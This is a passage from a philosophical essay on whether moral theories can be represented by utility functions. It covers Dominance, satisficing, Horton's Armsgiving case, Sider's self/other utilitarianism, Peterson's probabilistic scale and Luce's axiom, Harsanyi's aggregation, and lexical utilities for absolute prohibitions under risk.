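| Dominance | If the theory permits x and forbids y on one menu, it forbids y on every menu that contains x | If A and B both contain x and y, and x ∈ Rᵢ(A) but y ∉ Rᵢ(A), then y ∉ Rᵢ(B) |

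Side constraints violate Agent Neutrality because, under them, the same two worlds rank differently for Abe and Bert. This only means that each man needs his own ranking. The other two conditions guarantee that ranking, so we can consider one agent at a time.

Dominance is less obvious than the other conditions. Suppose both routes are open and the captain is permitted to go east but not west. According to Dominance, going west is then wrong on every menu that includes going east, even if we open a northern channel or rule out staying in harbour. The captain's two-clause theory satisfies Dominance, but it violates No Moral Dilemmas, though only on menus where every act kills an innocent person.

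A ranking guarantees both conditions. A finite menu always has a top, and if x is at the top of a menu that includes y and y is not, y ranks below x on every menu that contains both. To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking from menus of two. In this ranking, x is at least as high as y if the theory permits x when x and y are the only options. Since every such menu has a permitted option, any two worlds are comparable.

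We still have to show that the ranking is transitive. Suppose that x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, but x does not rank as high as z. Then the theory forbids x when only x and z are available, so it must permit z. We now put all three worlds on one menu.

- x is wrong, because z is available and Dominance carries over the verdict from the pair.
- y is wrong too. If the theory permitted y here while forbidding x, Dominance would make x wrong in a straight choice between x and y, and we assumed it was not.
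- z is wrong for a similar reason, since otherwise y would be wrong in a straight choice between y and z.

Every option is then wrong, which No Moral Dilemmas rules out, so the ranking must be transitive. The ranking also correctly identifies which acts are wrong on larger menus. If an act is wrong when only one alternative is available, it is wrong on every menu that includes both. And if an act is wrong on a large menu, it is also wrong when the only alternative is an act that menu permits.

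If a theory meets the conditions, its verdicts on pairs of outcomes therefore determine its verdicts on all larger menus. With ten outcomes, for example, the verdicts on the 45 pairs determine those on all 968 menus of three or more.

### Good enough

Some philosophers think morality requires only results that are good enough, a view called satisficing. Brown tests a made-up version that permits an act if it produces at least 80% as much total welfare as every alternative. He applies it to two menus, naming each world by its welfare.

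| Menu | Pass mark | Permitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100, 120 | 80 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

The theory forbids 80 on the upper menu while permitting 100. Since 100 is also on the lower menu, Dominance implies that 80 should be wrong there too, but the theory permits it. No assignment of utilities can represent the theory's verdicts on pairs of worlds. The theory permits both 80 and 100 when they are the only options, so they need the same utility. The same is true of 100 and 120. But in a choice between 80 and 120 the theory forbids 80, so 80 needs a lower utility than 120.

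The theory assigns each world a number, its welfare, but doesn't require us to pick the highest. It combines one function with a different rule, and that rule needs a more informative scale than maximizing does. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen points out in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* that satisficing needs a ratio scale, one with a true zero. If we add 100 to every figure on the upper menu, they become 200, 180 and 220. The pass mark is then 176, and the world that failed now passes. A von Neumann–Morgenstern function allows that shift, so "0.8 of the best" is meaningless on its scale.

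The rule also fails when every option has negative value. If the only options are worth −100 and −110, an act must be worth at least 0.8 × −100 = −80 to be permissible. Neither is, so both are wrong, and the agent faces a moral dilemma under a theory meant to be undemanding.

Peterson uses satisficing to represent supererogatory acts, which go beyond what morality requires. In his example, Brutus has five ways of dealing with Caesar, each with an ordinal score. Murdering him and doing nothing are forbidden and score 0. Imprisoning him and forcing him to resign are permitted and score 1. Kindly asking him to resign goes beyond duty and scores 2. If 1 is a fixed pass mark, satisficing doesn't conflict with Dominance, because an act that passes on one menu passes on all of them. But for the same reason, a theory with a fixed mark can't require the captain to go west only when the eastern channel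 is closed.

### All or nothing

Great sacrifices cause a similar problem even without a pass mark. The philosopher Joe Horton published the standard case in 2017, and *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) calls it Armsgiving. Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both arms, or save both children and lose both arms. It seems that you may do nothing, since losing both arms is a lot to ask, and of course you may save both. But saving only one seems wrong, because you could save the other as well with no further sacrifice.

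Now suppose you can reach only one of the children. Saving that child is heroic but optional. Yet on the menu of three options, doing nothing was permitted and saving one child was wrong, so Dominance implies that saving one child is wrong whenever you could do nothing instead, including when the rescue is heroic. These verdicts therefore violate Dominance, and maximizing a utility function cannot reproduce them.

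Horton worried that if doing nothing is permitted and saving only one child is wrong, then it seems you ought to save neither child rather than just one, yet a good moral view would hardly discourage anyone from saving a child. His solution makes your duties depend on what you are willing to do. You may do nothing if you are unwilling to lose your arms. But if you are willing to lose them to save one child, you ought to save both or, failing that, one.

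A utility function can represent the willing rescuer's verdicts by assigning 2 to saving both, 1 to saving one and 0 to doing nothing. An unwilling person's verdicts still violate Dominance, provided that she too may save a child when she can reach only that child. The solution also faces two other objections. Anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so on Horton's view nobody who does so goes beyond duty. And Pummer finds it odd that a scrooge should be required to do less than someone who is willing to help but in the end holds back.

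Pummer keeps the original verdicts and denies that they lead to the bad advice. In his harsher case, one button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and also keeps one more child from losing a foot. Pressing either drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may press neither, and it seems wrong to press the button that needlessly lets a child lose a foot. But it would be absurd to say that if you are not going to press the better button, you ought to let a hundred children die. Pummer thinks you have a conditional permission to press the worse button if you won't press the better one.

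On this view, a wrong act can be morally better than a permitted one. Muñoz's *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* discusses the same puzzle about charity, where giving to a wasteful organization can seem wrong even though it is better than giving nothing, which is permitted. If we rank Pummer's options by moral goodness, the wrong act falls between two permitted ones. We therefore can't get the verdicts from that ranking by permitting only the top act or by permitting every act above some cutoff.

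### Two rankings

Two utility functions can represent a moral theory that one cannot. In *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, Sider (1993) wanted to allow for a difference between what we owe to others and what we owe to ourselves, which he thought went against the letter of utilitarianism but not its spirit. His theory, self/other utilitarianism, ranks outcomes twice, once by everyone's welfare and once by the welfare of everyone except the agent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the theory permits an act unless some alternative is higher on both rankings.

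Suppose you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache. Taking the aspirin relieves more pain in total, but giving it away is better for everyone else. Neither option ranks higher both ways, so you may do either, whereas ordinary utilitarianism would require you to take the aspirin.

Sider's theory lets you sacrifice yourself but not favour yourself. Suppose that you and two strangers are in equal pain and you have two opioid tablets. You need both because you have built up a tolerance, while each stranger needs only one. Giving the tablets away is better overall and better for others, so the theory requires it, though it seems you may keep your own medicine. Schefflerian utilitarianism, a variant that Portmore discusses, replaces total welfare with an adjusted total in which the agent's own welfare counts ten times. If relief is worth 1 to each person, keeping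 the tablets scores 10 on the adjusted total and 0 on others' welfare, while giving them away scores 2 on both. Neither option is better on both measures, so you may do either.

The same theory gives all the verdicts in Horton's case if we choose suitable numbers. Suppose each child's life is worth 100 and your arms are worth 30 to you.

| Option | Welfare of others | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|
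| Do nothing | 0 | 10 × 30 = 300 |
| Save one child | 100 | 100 |
| Save both children | 200 | 200 |

Saving both children beats saving one on both rankings, so saving one is wrong. Doing nothing is permitted because no option beats it on both rankings. Saving both is also permitted, because only doing nothing beats it on either ranking, and doing nothing is worse for others. If you can reach only one child, saving both is no longer an option, so saving one becomes permitted.

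This representation also makes predictions that could be wrong. With four children within reach, saving them all would score 400 on both rankings, more than doing nothing, so the sacrifice would become a duty. Pummer's buttons are a harder test. If your life is worth as much to you as each child's is to that child, pressing nothing has an adjusted total of ten lives, while saving the hundred scores at least a hundred lives on both rankings, so the theory requires you to burn to save them. The multiplier would have to exceed 100 for the theory to let you refuse, and the encyclopedia already describes ten as seemingly arbitrary.

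In Brown's slightly different version of Sider's theory, an act is permitted if it comes top, or ties for top, on at least one of the rankings. The two versions always give the same verdict when there are only two options, but they can differ about compromises.

| Option | Agent's welfare | Others' welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep most | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Share | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Give everything | 0 | 7 | 7 |

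On Brown's wording, you may keep most or give everything, but sharing is wrong because it comes second on both rankings. On the encyclopedia's wording, you may also share, because keeping most is worse for others and giving everything is worse in total. The encyclopedia's wording surely gives the more sensible verdict, and it also makes the theory easier to predict. An act is permitted or not depending on how it compares with each alternative separately, so the verdicts on pairs still settle every larger menu, even though the theory violates Dominance. On Brown's wording they do not, because sharing is permitted against either alternative alone but wrong when both are available.

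Philosophers disagree about whether such a theory is still utilitarian. Splawn (2001), in *The Self-other Asymmetry and Act-utilitarianism*, claims that no recognizably act-utilitarian theory can include the difference between self and others. Ashford (2001), in *A Response to Splawn*, replies that Sider's theory requires agents to maximize overall welfare, with the single exception of their own, though she thinks it misses other parts of common sense. Whether the theory counts as utilitarian matters less for matching verdicts than its form, which is a pair of utility functions and a fixed rule for combining them.

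### When every act is wrong

Moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, pose a simpler problem for a utility function. Any finite set of options has at least one with the highest number, and maximizing permits it. The captain's function therefore failed on menus where every act kills somebody, and changing its numbers won't help. With infinitely many options, even utilitarianism can forbid everything. Suikkanen describes a case of Portmore's in which God will make total welfare equal to any whole number you name, and whatever you name, you could have named a higher one.

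Suikkanen's main example is more ordinary. David has promised to telephone his wife at exactly five o'clock and, forgetting this, has promised to telephone a friend at the same time. A theory might count all his options as wrong, including calling nobody. It might also require him to make each call, though he can't make both. If requiring an act implies that every alternative is wrong, then all his options are still wrong, because each call rules out the other.

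An incomplete ranking can allow for such cases. Peterson suggests that when you must violate either your brother's rights or your sister's, neither option is better and they are not equally good. Whether this is a dilemma depends on what we mean by "best". A greatest option is at least as good as every alternative, while a maximal option is one that no alternative is better than. In a complete ranking these are the same, but when the only two options are incomparable, neither is greatest and both are maximal. A theory that permits only greatest options then permits neither, which makes the case a dilemma, while a theory that permits maximal options lets you choose either.

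Brown thinks consequentialists should permit maximal options. Suppose a friend promises to show you what is, strictly speaking, one of the most impressive sights in Britain, and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. You could complain if Stonehenge were more impressive, but not if the two were incomparable. Dreier likewise finds it hard to see why two acts should both be wrong just because neither is better. If they are right, incomplete rankings produce no dilemmas on finite menus. But their argument is about which options count as best, and somebody who only wants to reproduce a theory's verdicts can use whichever rule fits those verdicts.

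The stricter rule easily produces too many dilemmas. Suppose keeping a promise and preventing pain are always incomparable. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon tells you that if you keep the promise, your friend will suffer twenty years of excruciating pain. Suikkanen points out that the theory counts this as a dilemma, though even people who believe moral dilemmas exist wouldn't.

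He sketches a better version, with a set of admissible rankings that trade one value off against another at different rates. Suppose the admissible utility functions treat a broken promise as equivalent to anything from 3 to 30 units of pain. If keeping your promise would cause 10 units, some functions rank keeping it higher and others rank breaking it higher. No act is best on all of them, so the strict rule gives a dilemma. If keeping it would cause 10,000 units, they all rank breaking it higher, so the demon's threat poses no dilemma. Peterson notes that we can give up completeness if we represent value by vectors, or lists of numbers. Here each act could have a list with one entry for each admissible function. Suikkanen suspects that we would have to use our intuitions about dilemmas to set the limits. Even so, once set at 3 and 30, the limits apply to promises we have not yet considered.

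Peterson also proposes cyclic rankings, in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A. Every option then has a better alternative, so every option is wrong. No utility function can represent such a ranking, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. Cyclic rankings also fit real dilemmas badly. For David, a cycle would have to rank calling nobody above at least one of the calls. If the captain can only choose which of three swimmers to run down, a cycle makes all three killings wrong. But if one swimmer drifts out of reach, the same ranking requires her to kill a particular one of the other two, whereas an absolute prohibition still forbids killing either.

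We can represent the captain's theory more simply by keeping her original utility function and adding one condition, a floor. An act is then permitted only if it has the highest utility on the menu and that utility is at least as high as that of staying in harbour. When every act kills someone, every act scores −1, which is below the floor, so every act is wrong. On other menus the floor changes nothing. Because the floor is set by an outcome rather than a number, rescaling the utilities doesn't change which acts are permitted.

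Suikkanen objects that absolute thresholds of this general kind make too many options wrong. Suppose that letting go of a button will break Timothy's arm and continuing to press it will kill five billion people. If breaking an arm falls below the floor, both options are wrong, but most people think you should obviously let go. This is a good objection to a floor as an account of common sense, but it doesn't apply to the captain's function, because on her theory every killing is wrong, however many people die otherwise.

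His other ways of generating dilemmas run into similar trouble:

- We could permit an act only if it is at least 15% better than every alternative, but then nobody could buy one of several equally good chocolate bars.
- We could permit an act only if it comes first on two rankings, such as what is good for David's wife and what is good for his friend. But buying one brand of soap is worse for the makers of another, so we would face dilemmas whenever we went shopping.
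- We could let the ranking depend on what the agent actually does. If a couple have a child who would strongly prefer not to exist, it would have been better not to have it; if they don't, only their own wish for a child counts, and it would have been better to have one. This works because the choice affects whose preferences exist, which David's telephone calls do not.
- We could add impossible acts to the menu, such as David calling both people at once, so that everything he can do is second best. But some impossible act would nearly always be better than anything we can do. We might include only acts that the agent has made impossible through her own fault, but that leaves out a mother whom someone else forces to choose which of her children will die.

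Suikkanen concludes that each construction either puts dilemmas in the wrong places or relies on assumptions supported only by the fact that they put dilemmas in the right places. This matters if we want to use the ranking to find out which cases are dilemmas. If a theory already identifies its dilemmas, a representation can build those verdicts in, as the floor does. The difficulty is greater with common sense, which gives us a collection of cases and no general rule, so assumptions that we adjust separately for each known dilemma will not help us recognize the next one.

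### Writing the menu into the outcome

We could avoid all these devices by including the menu in the description of each outcome. In Brown's satisficing example, we would replace the world worth 80 with two outcomes, "80 when 120 was available" and "80 when nothing better than 100 was available", and give the first a lower utility. Brown objects that too many rankings would then fit the theory, just as they did with pairs of worlds and people, because we never choose between outcomes from different menus.

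The loss of prediction is more serious. Each of ten outcomes appears on 512 different menus, so labelling every outcome with its menu turns ten outcomes into 5,120. No outcome on a menu of three or more is then the same as any outcome on a menu of two, so the verdicts on the 45 pairs, which used to determine the verdicts on the other 968 menus, no longer determine any of them. We could know that the captain must go east when her only alternative is going west, and still have no idea whether she may go west when she could also stay in harbour. Satisficing without the labels does not maximize a utility function, but the pairs still determine every larger menu, because an act is permissible there exactly when it is permissible against each alternative alone.

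We give up less if we record only one feature of the menu. In Horton's case, we can describe each outcome by whether the agent let a child die whom she could have saved without further sacrifice. We assign 0 to outcomes in which she did, and 1 to doing nothing, to saving both children and to saving the only child within reach. One function then matches all the verdicts, and it also applies to new cases. Under this function, saving three children out of four is wrong if the agent could save the fourth without further sacrifice, but permissible if saving the fourth would also blind her.

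However, this function scores saving both children no higher than doing nothing, because when a theory permits exactly the acts with the highest utility, all the permitted acts on a menu must tie. A single function used in that way can represent a sacrifice as optional, but not also as better than doing nothing. The pair of rankings can represent it as both, since neither act beats the other on both rankings and saving the two children is still far better for others.

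## Putting the ranking on a numerical scale

When we know the result of every act, a utility function only has to put the acts in the right order. A commenter in *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* writes that it is enough to give the best act a higher number than anything else, which is correct when outcomes are certain. Brown's theorem also assumes that outcomes are certain. For simplicity, he sets aside the probabilities an agent attaches to the results of her acts, so his rankings contain worlds but no lotteries.

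Suppose a theory tells people to keep as many of their promises as they can. Ruth has promised to deliver nine letters today. If she goes by bicycle, she is sure to deliver four. If she waits for an unreliable bus, she has an even chance of delivering all nine and an even chance of delivering none. We can score each outcome by the number of promises she keeps, or by the square root of that number.

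| Promises kept | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Even chance of 9 or 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Both scales rank known numbers of letters in the same order, since a larger number has a larger square root. But on the first scale Ruth should wait for the bus, and on the second she should cycle. The result is the same if we judge her general policy by its average results. Waiting for the bus every day averages 4.5 on the first scale and 1.5 on the second, while cycling every day averages 4 on the first and 2 on the second.

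Peterson distinguishes between an ethics of duty that requires fulfilling as many duties as possible in fact and one that requires maximizing the expected fulfilment of duties. On the first version, what Ruth should do depends on whether the bus will come, which she doesn't know. On the second, it depends on how much the ninth letter counts compared with the first. The rule "keep as many promises as you can" doesn't specify this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would determine it from judgements about lotteries, but the method works only for theories that satisfy their axioms. Other philosophers have looked for a numerical scale that could be used with any moral theory.

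### A number for every verdict

In *Act and value*, Oddie and Milne (1991) claimed that expected value can represent every moral theory. As Peterson explains their argument, a moral theory orders acts by sorting them into a finite number of categories, such as wrong, permitted and admirable. Oddie and Milne call a theory consequentialist if it assigns values to states of affairs, calculates an act's value from the values and probabilities of its possible consequences, and categorizes the act by that value alone. They add three conditions on the calculation, which together make an act's value equal to its expected utility. According to their theorem, every moral theory has a counterpart of this kind that puts acts in the same order, provided the axioms of expected utility hold for all consequences.

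Such a counterpart is easy to build if outcomes include the acts that lead to them, because we can then give every outcome the value of its act. In Peterson's example, kindly asking Caesar to resign scored 2, the highest of Brutus's five options. We can assign 2 to every outcome that begins with the request, whether Caesar agrees, laughs or has Brutus arrested. The expected value of asking is then 2 whatever the probabilities.

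These numbers obey the expected value rule, but they don't measure how much better one act is than another. If we change every 2 to 50, the acts stay in the same order. So a theory can have an expected-value counterpart without specifying how large those differences are. The counterpart doesn't help Ruth either, since we would need to know how the theory ranks waiting for the bus before we could assign that act a number.

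Erik Carlson complained in 1995 that sorting acts into categories does not by itself rank an agent's alternatives. Peterson replies that we can add categories until each place in the ranking has its own. Peterson himself objects to Oddie and Milne's assumption that the value of every consequence is a real number. Of any two real numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so the assumption excludes consequences that we cannot compare. Their counterpart theory also counts an act as right exactly when its consequences are at least as good as those of every alternative. Every finite menu therefore contains a right act, so a theory with genuine moral dilemmas has no counterpart, and the claim that every theory has one is false.

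Peterson also objects that any two real numbers are only a finite distance apart. If violating a right counts as minus 1,000 and each delivered letter is worth one, then 1,001 letters outweigh the violation. Nozick would say that violating the right is infinitely worse than respecting it. This is a weaker objection to the theorem, because when each outcome takes the value of the act that led to it, as with Brutus, nobody adds up small goods to outweigh a wrong. The objection applies once we want the numbers to measure how bad a violation is, not only to mark which acts are wrong.

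*Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* reaches a more moderate conclusion than Oddie and Milne do. It argues that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of the theories that compete with consequentialism, but that some other versions fit less easily.

### From certainty to utility

Peterson notes that lists of numbers, including the lexical scales used for absolute prohibitions, could represent the theories that real numbers can't. But he wants a single method for all theories, and he bases it on uncertainty. Outside thought experiments, we are never quite sure what an act will lead to. A bullet aimed at one person may hit the person beside him, who would have become a cruel dictator. Even someone whose theory forbids breaking any promise may be unsure whether he made one. In Peterson's example, a borrower is fairly certain that he promised a librarian to return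 a book today, but there is a small chance that he never did, so the probability that he must return it is put at 0.99.

For a menu B, let p(x, B) be the probability that act x has the highest moral status in B, according to some theory. This can mean either what a person who holds the theory believes or what an ideally rational person ought to believe. If A is a smaller menu drawn from B, let p(A, B) be the probability that the best act in B is one of those in A. Peterson then borrows an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 for the probabilities with which people choose things:

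p(x, B) = p(x, A) × p(A, B)

He illustrates it with a woman choosing from a wine list that has two reds and two whites. If she is equally likely to choose either colour, and then equally likely to choose either wine of that colour, she chooses each bottle with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. According to the axiom, it makes no difference whether she chooses a colour first or chooses a bottle directly with these probabilities.

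A utility function follows in three steps:

- Let u(x) = k × p(x, B), where B is the full menu and k is any positive number.
- Since only one act can be the best, p(A, B) is the sum of p(y, B) for all the acts y in A.
- The axiom implies that p(x, A) = p(x, B) / p(A, B). Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives p(x, A) = u(x) / Σu(y), where the sum covers all the acts y in A.

Any other function that satisfies the last formula is u multiplied by a constant, so ratios of utilities are meaningful here, as they are not on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. For the borrower, returning the book has probability 0.99 and keeping it has 0.01, so the ratio of their utilities is 0.99/0.01 = 99. We can write the utilities as 99 and 1 or as 990 and 10, but returning the book always has 99 times the utility of keeping it. (The second step rules out ties. If two acts were certain to be equally good and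 better than the rest, each would have probability 1 and the sum would be 2, so we would have to split the probability between them.)

The formula also determines how the probabilities change when the available options change. Suppose the captain picks up faint distress calls and thinks the right course is east with probability 0.6, north with 0.3 and west with 0.1. If fog closes the northern channel, her probability for east must rise to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86, so that east remains six times as likely as west.

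Peterson believes that this method can represent both absolute prohibitions and dilemmas. It represents the conviction that murder is infinitely worse than not murdering as a probability close to one that a person ought not to murder. Someone who must violate either her brother's rights or her sister's gives each option some probability of having the higher status. But if she gives each a probability of one half, their utilities are equal, as they would be for two equally good ways of spending an afternoon. Peterson answers that she has to choose anyway, and that for the purpose of choosing, a dilemma is not fundamentally different from any other case. He may be right, but a function that matches a theory's verdicts has to distinguish two wrong acts from two permitted ones.

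### What the ratio measures

Very little depends on the library book, and the ratio is as high as ninety-nine to one only because the borrower is nearly sure that he made the promise. If a surgeon thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she ought to perform a dangerous operation on a patient who may die without it, operating has only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the utility of not operating, even though a life is at stake.

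Peterson's scale can even give a trivial duty more utility than a grave one when someone must choose between them. Suppose another borrower's theory tells him to save a life if he can and otherwise to keep his promises. Just before the library closes, he hears what may be a child calling from the river, though he thinks it is nine times as likely to be a bird. The probability that returning the book is right is then 0.9, and the probability that going to the river is right is 0.1. Returning the book therefore gets nine times the utility, but surely he should go to the river.

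The act with the highest utility on this scale is always the one most likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the rule that people should do whatever is most likely to be right given the facts, citing Jackson's example of a physician, Jill. She knows that either drug B or drug C is the best treatment, but not which, so each has a probability of about a half of being right. The safe drug A has almost no chance of being right, so it gets the lowest utility, although it is the one she should prescribe.

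Peterson could reply that an act's moral status should depend on what the agent knows. Jill would then be nearly certain that she ought to prescribe drug A, and the borrower that he ought to go to the river. This gives the right order, but the theory must then weigh probabilities against stakes before we can assign any utilities, and we wanted cardinal numbers partly to do that weighing. This reply also removes much of the doubt from which Peterson derives his scale. And it doesn't fit his example of the stray bullet, since killing a future dictator by accident can only be right because of facts the gunman doesn't know.

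The numbers can't be averaged either. Suppose the first borrower could give the book to a courier who has an even chance of delivering it on time. Averaging 99 and 1 would give this option a utility of 50. But on Peterson's scale, its utility depends on how likely it is to be the best thing to do, which is very unlikely if the borrower can easily return the book himself. Nothing in Luce's axiom requires that utility to be 50. A von Neumann–Morgenstern function obeys the averaging rule because its axioms are about lotteries, whereas Luce's axiom is about menus. Peterson's scale is cardinal, but Ruth can't use it to decide about the bus.

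### Two boats going east

The economist Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom itself in 1960, because it gives the wrong probabilities when we add a near-duplicate of an option to a menu. For a moral version of his objection, suppose the captain thinks east and west are equally likely to be right. She can go west only in a launch, but she can go east in either of two identical lifeboats. When only two of the three boats are available, each has a probability of 1/2. All three therefore have the same utility, and when all three are available, Luce's formula gives each a probability of 1/3. Her probability that she should go west has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3 merely because there is a second lifeboat.

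It would be more sensible to give the launch a probability of 1/2 and each lifeboat 1/4. But then the launch is twice as likely to be right as the first lifeboat when all three are available, and only equally likely when the second lifeboat is missing. No single utility function can give both ratios. Enough duplicates can also make it doubtful that the borrower should return the library book. If he could keep it on any of 99 shelves, and returning it is 99 times as likely to be right as putting it on any particular shelf, his probability that he should return it falls from 0.99 to 0.5.

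Peterson's wine list doesn't reveal this problem because it groups similar wines together, but Luce's axiom has to hold for every way of dividing up a menu. If A contains the two lifeboats, the sensible probabilities satisfy the axiom, since 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2. If A contains the launch and one lifeboat, they violate it, because the axiom requires the launch to have a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, when it should have 1/2.

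One could reply by counting two acts as different only if they differ in a morally relevant way, much as Broome did with outcomes. The captain would then have one way of going east. This works for exact duplicates, but suppose one lifeboat carries a blanket for the survivors. The blanket matters a little, so the two acts are now different. It matters too little to affect the choice between east and west, so each lifeboat is still about as likely to be right as the launch, and the two lifeboats should have about the same utility. But between the lifeboats, the captain is almost certain that she should take the one with the blanket, so it should have many times the utility of the other.

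In *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter finds the same conflict in Peterson's 2008 book, which derives utilities from people's uncertainty about their own choices. Suppose you are equally likely to choose a photograph or $30, and three times as likely to choose the photograph as $20. Then $30 has three times the utility of $20, which implies that you would choose $20 over $30 a quarter of the time, though nobody would do that.

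A defender of Peterson in the same discussion distinguishes your odds before you know the utilities from your odds afterwards. The initial odds have to be consistent, so you must begin by thinking you are three times as likely to choose $30 as $20. Once you work out that $30 has the higher utility, you become certain that you will choose it. This makes the arithmetic consistent, but it requires you to begin with a doubt that hardly anyone has. The captain, too, would have to begin by seriously doubting whether she should take the blanket.

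Peterson's argument appeared in a journal as *A Royal Road to Consequentialism?* (2010). The abstract still emphasizes the need for a cardinal ranking of acts, but it doesn't mention the "probabilistic account of moral obligations" announced in the abstract of the 2008 draft. The omission alone doesn't show that he had abandoned the construction. In later work he took up other ideas that rely less on certainty. *Cost-benefit analysis and non-utilitarian ethics* (Lowry and Peterson 2012) accounts for absolute rights by filtering the inputs or outputs of a cost-benefit analysis.

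Peterson has also argued that rightness comes in degrees, which Crisp (2016) denies in *Rightness, parsimony, and consequentialism*. A cardinal scale would suit degrees of rightness better than degrees of certainty. Letting a child drown could then be much further from right than returning a book late, however sure we were that each was wrong. But we would still need a way to measure the degrees.

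### Lotteries and amounts of good

Lotteries are the best-known way to measure distances between outcomes, but philosophers dispute whether those distances are amounts of moral value. The dispute matters most to utilitarians, because they add up numbers for different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism for fixed populations from essentially three premises: expected utility theory holds, everyone counts equally, and we ought to prefer one option to another if it gives every individual better prospects.

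The proof also assumes that two options are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. The overall utility of an option then depends only on its utility for each person. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of each of two options. Each person's utility for the lottery is halfway between her utilities for the two options, and the lottery's overall utility is halfway between the options' overall utilities. The rule for combining individual utilities must therefore take halfway points to halfway points, and the same reasoning applies to every other probability. Only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, does this. If we put everyone's utilities on a common scale and count people equally, the weights are equal, so the best option is the one with the highest total utility.

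The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted this mathematics but denied that it establishes utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi's utilities are whatever numbers make the expected utility formula work. Those numbers could be the square roots of people's welfare, as on Ruth's second scale.

| Outcome | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
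|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Second | 9 | 4 | 13 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

A classical utilitarian would choose the first outcome, but Harsanyi's sum is higher for the second. All of Harsanyi's premises hold in this example, yet the resulting theory gives extra weight to whoever is worse off.

Harsanyi thought that the risks people will take for something show how much it matters to them. On his view, if Ann prefers 4 units of welfare for sure to an even chance of 9 or nothing, the first 4 units must matter more to her than the next 5. Sen and Weymark can answer that, like the judge who compared rescues, she may dislike gambling. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about utilitarians, who could rank sure outcomes by total welfare and still use any increasing function of that total as their utility function.

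This objection assumes that welfare has units before we ask anyone about lotteries. Hilary Greaves challenged that assumption in a 2017 defence of Harsanyi. She argued that words such as "well-being" do not already refer to one precise quantity, so we can use the lotteries to settle which quantity they refer to. If she is right, the table's welfare figures need an independent justification before they can count against Harsanyi. A utilitarian who claims to measure pleasure directly, by its intensity and duration, has such a justification and should take Sen and Weymark's objection seriously. Ruth's theory also has a natural unit, since anyone can count promises, but it does not specify that each promise kept adds the same amount of moral value.

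## Absolute prohibitions under risk

Ruth's theory lets the promises she keeps make up for those she breaks, and the only open question was at what rate. The captain's rule against killing allows no such trade-off, and it doesn't specify whether she may take an action that might kill someone. If the rule forbids every such action, however small the risk, it violates the continuity axiom, and no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent it.

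Let f be saving three people, g saving two and h killing a swimmer, so that f ≻ g ≻ h. The axiom requires that αf + (1−α)h ≻ g for some α strictly between 0 and 1. But this lottery has a positive probability, 1−α, of killing the swimmer, so the rule forbids it when the captain could save two people at no risk. Therefore g ≻ αf + (1−α)h for every α in that range, and the axiom fails. The same argument works if f is saving three million people.

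An absolutist, who believes that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do, could avoid this result by forbidding only acts that are certain to kill. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. The captain could steer at a swimmer who had one chance in a thousand of diving clear, if doing so would save enough lives. Huemer also considers forbidding every act that risks killing, or only those whose risk exceeds some limit.

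### Infinite, lexical and hyperreal utilities

The simplest way to forbid any risk of killing is to give a killing a utility of minus infinity. Any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity, so every course that might kill someone ranks below staying in harbour. But a one-in-a-billion chance of killing has the same expected utility as a certain killing, so all risky courses tie, whatever their risks and however many people they would save. This violates independence as well as continuity. Going east is better than going west, but if we add the same tiny risk of killing to both, neither is better. And if every course carries some risk, maximizing expected utility permits them all, including steering straight at the swimmer.

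In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney takes a fuller version of this idea from *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*. In this version, absolutely prohibited acts have a utility of minus infinity and absolutely obligatory acts have a utility of plus infinity. An act that might fulfil one duty and might violate another then has no expected utility, because the sum of plus infinity and minus infinity is undefined.

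The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that we can represent a ranking of lotteries over finitely many outcomes by lists of numbers, even without continuity, if the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence. Independence must hold for ties as well as for strict preferences. We compare the lists as we compare words in a dictionary, looking at a later entry only if the earlier ones are equal.

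The captain's utility needs only two entries. The first is the number of people a course can be expected to kill, where fewer is better. The second is the number it can be expected to save, where more is better, and it matters only when the first entries are tied. The dash through the fog has an even chance of saving ten people or killing a swimmer, so averaging each entry separately gives the pair (0.5, 5). The expected utility rule therefore still works, and independence holds too, because mixing two options with the same third one shrinks the differences between their pairs without reversing any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which the first entry records only whether an act violates the prohibition, so killing two people counts no worse than killing one.

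We can't replace these pairs with single real numbers, even if the numbers only have to give the right order and not the right averages. Suppose that, for each probability p of killing, one course carries that risk and saves one person, while another carries the same risk and saves nobody. The function must give the first course a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two. Gaps for different values of p can't overlap, because every course with a lower risk ranks above every course with a higher one. Each gap contains a fraction, so every probability would need its own fraction. There aren't enough fractions for this, because they can all be put in an endless numbered list, and Cantor proved that no such list can contain every number between 0 and 1.

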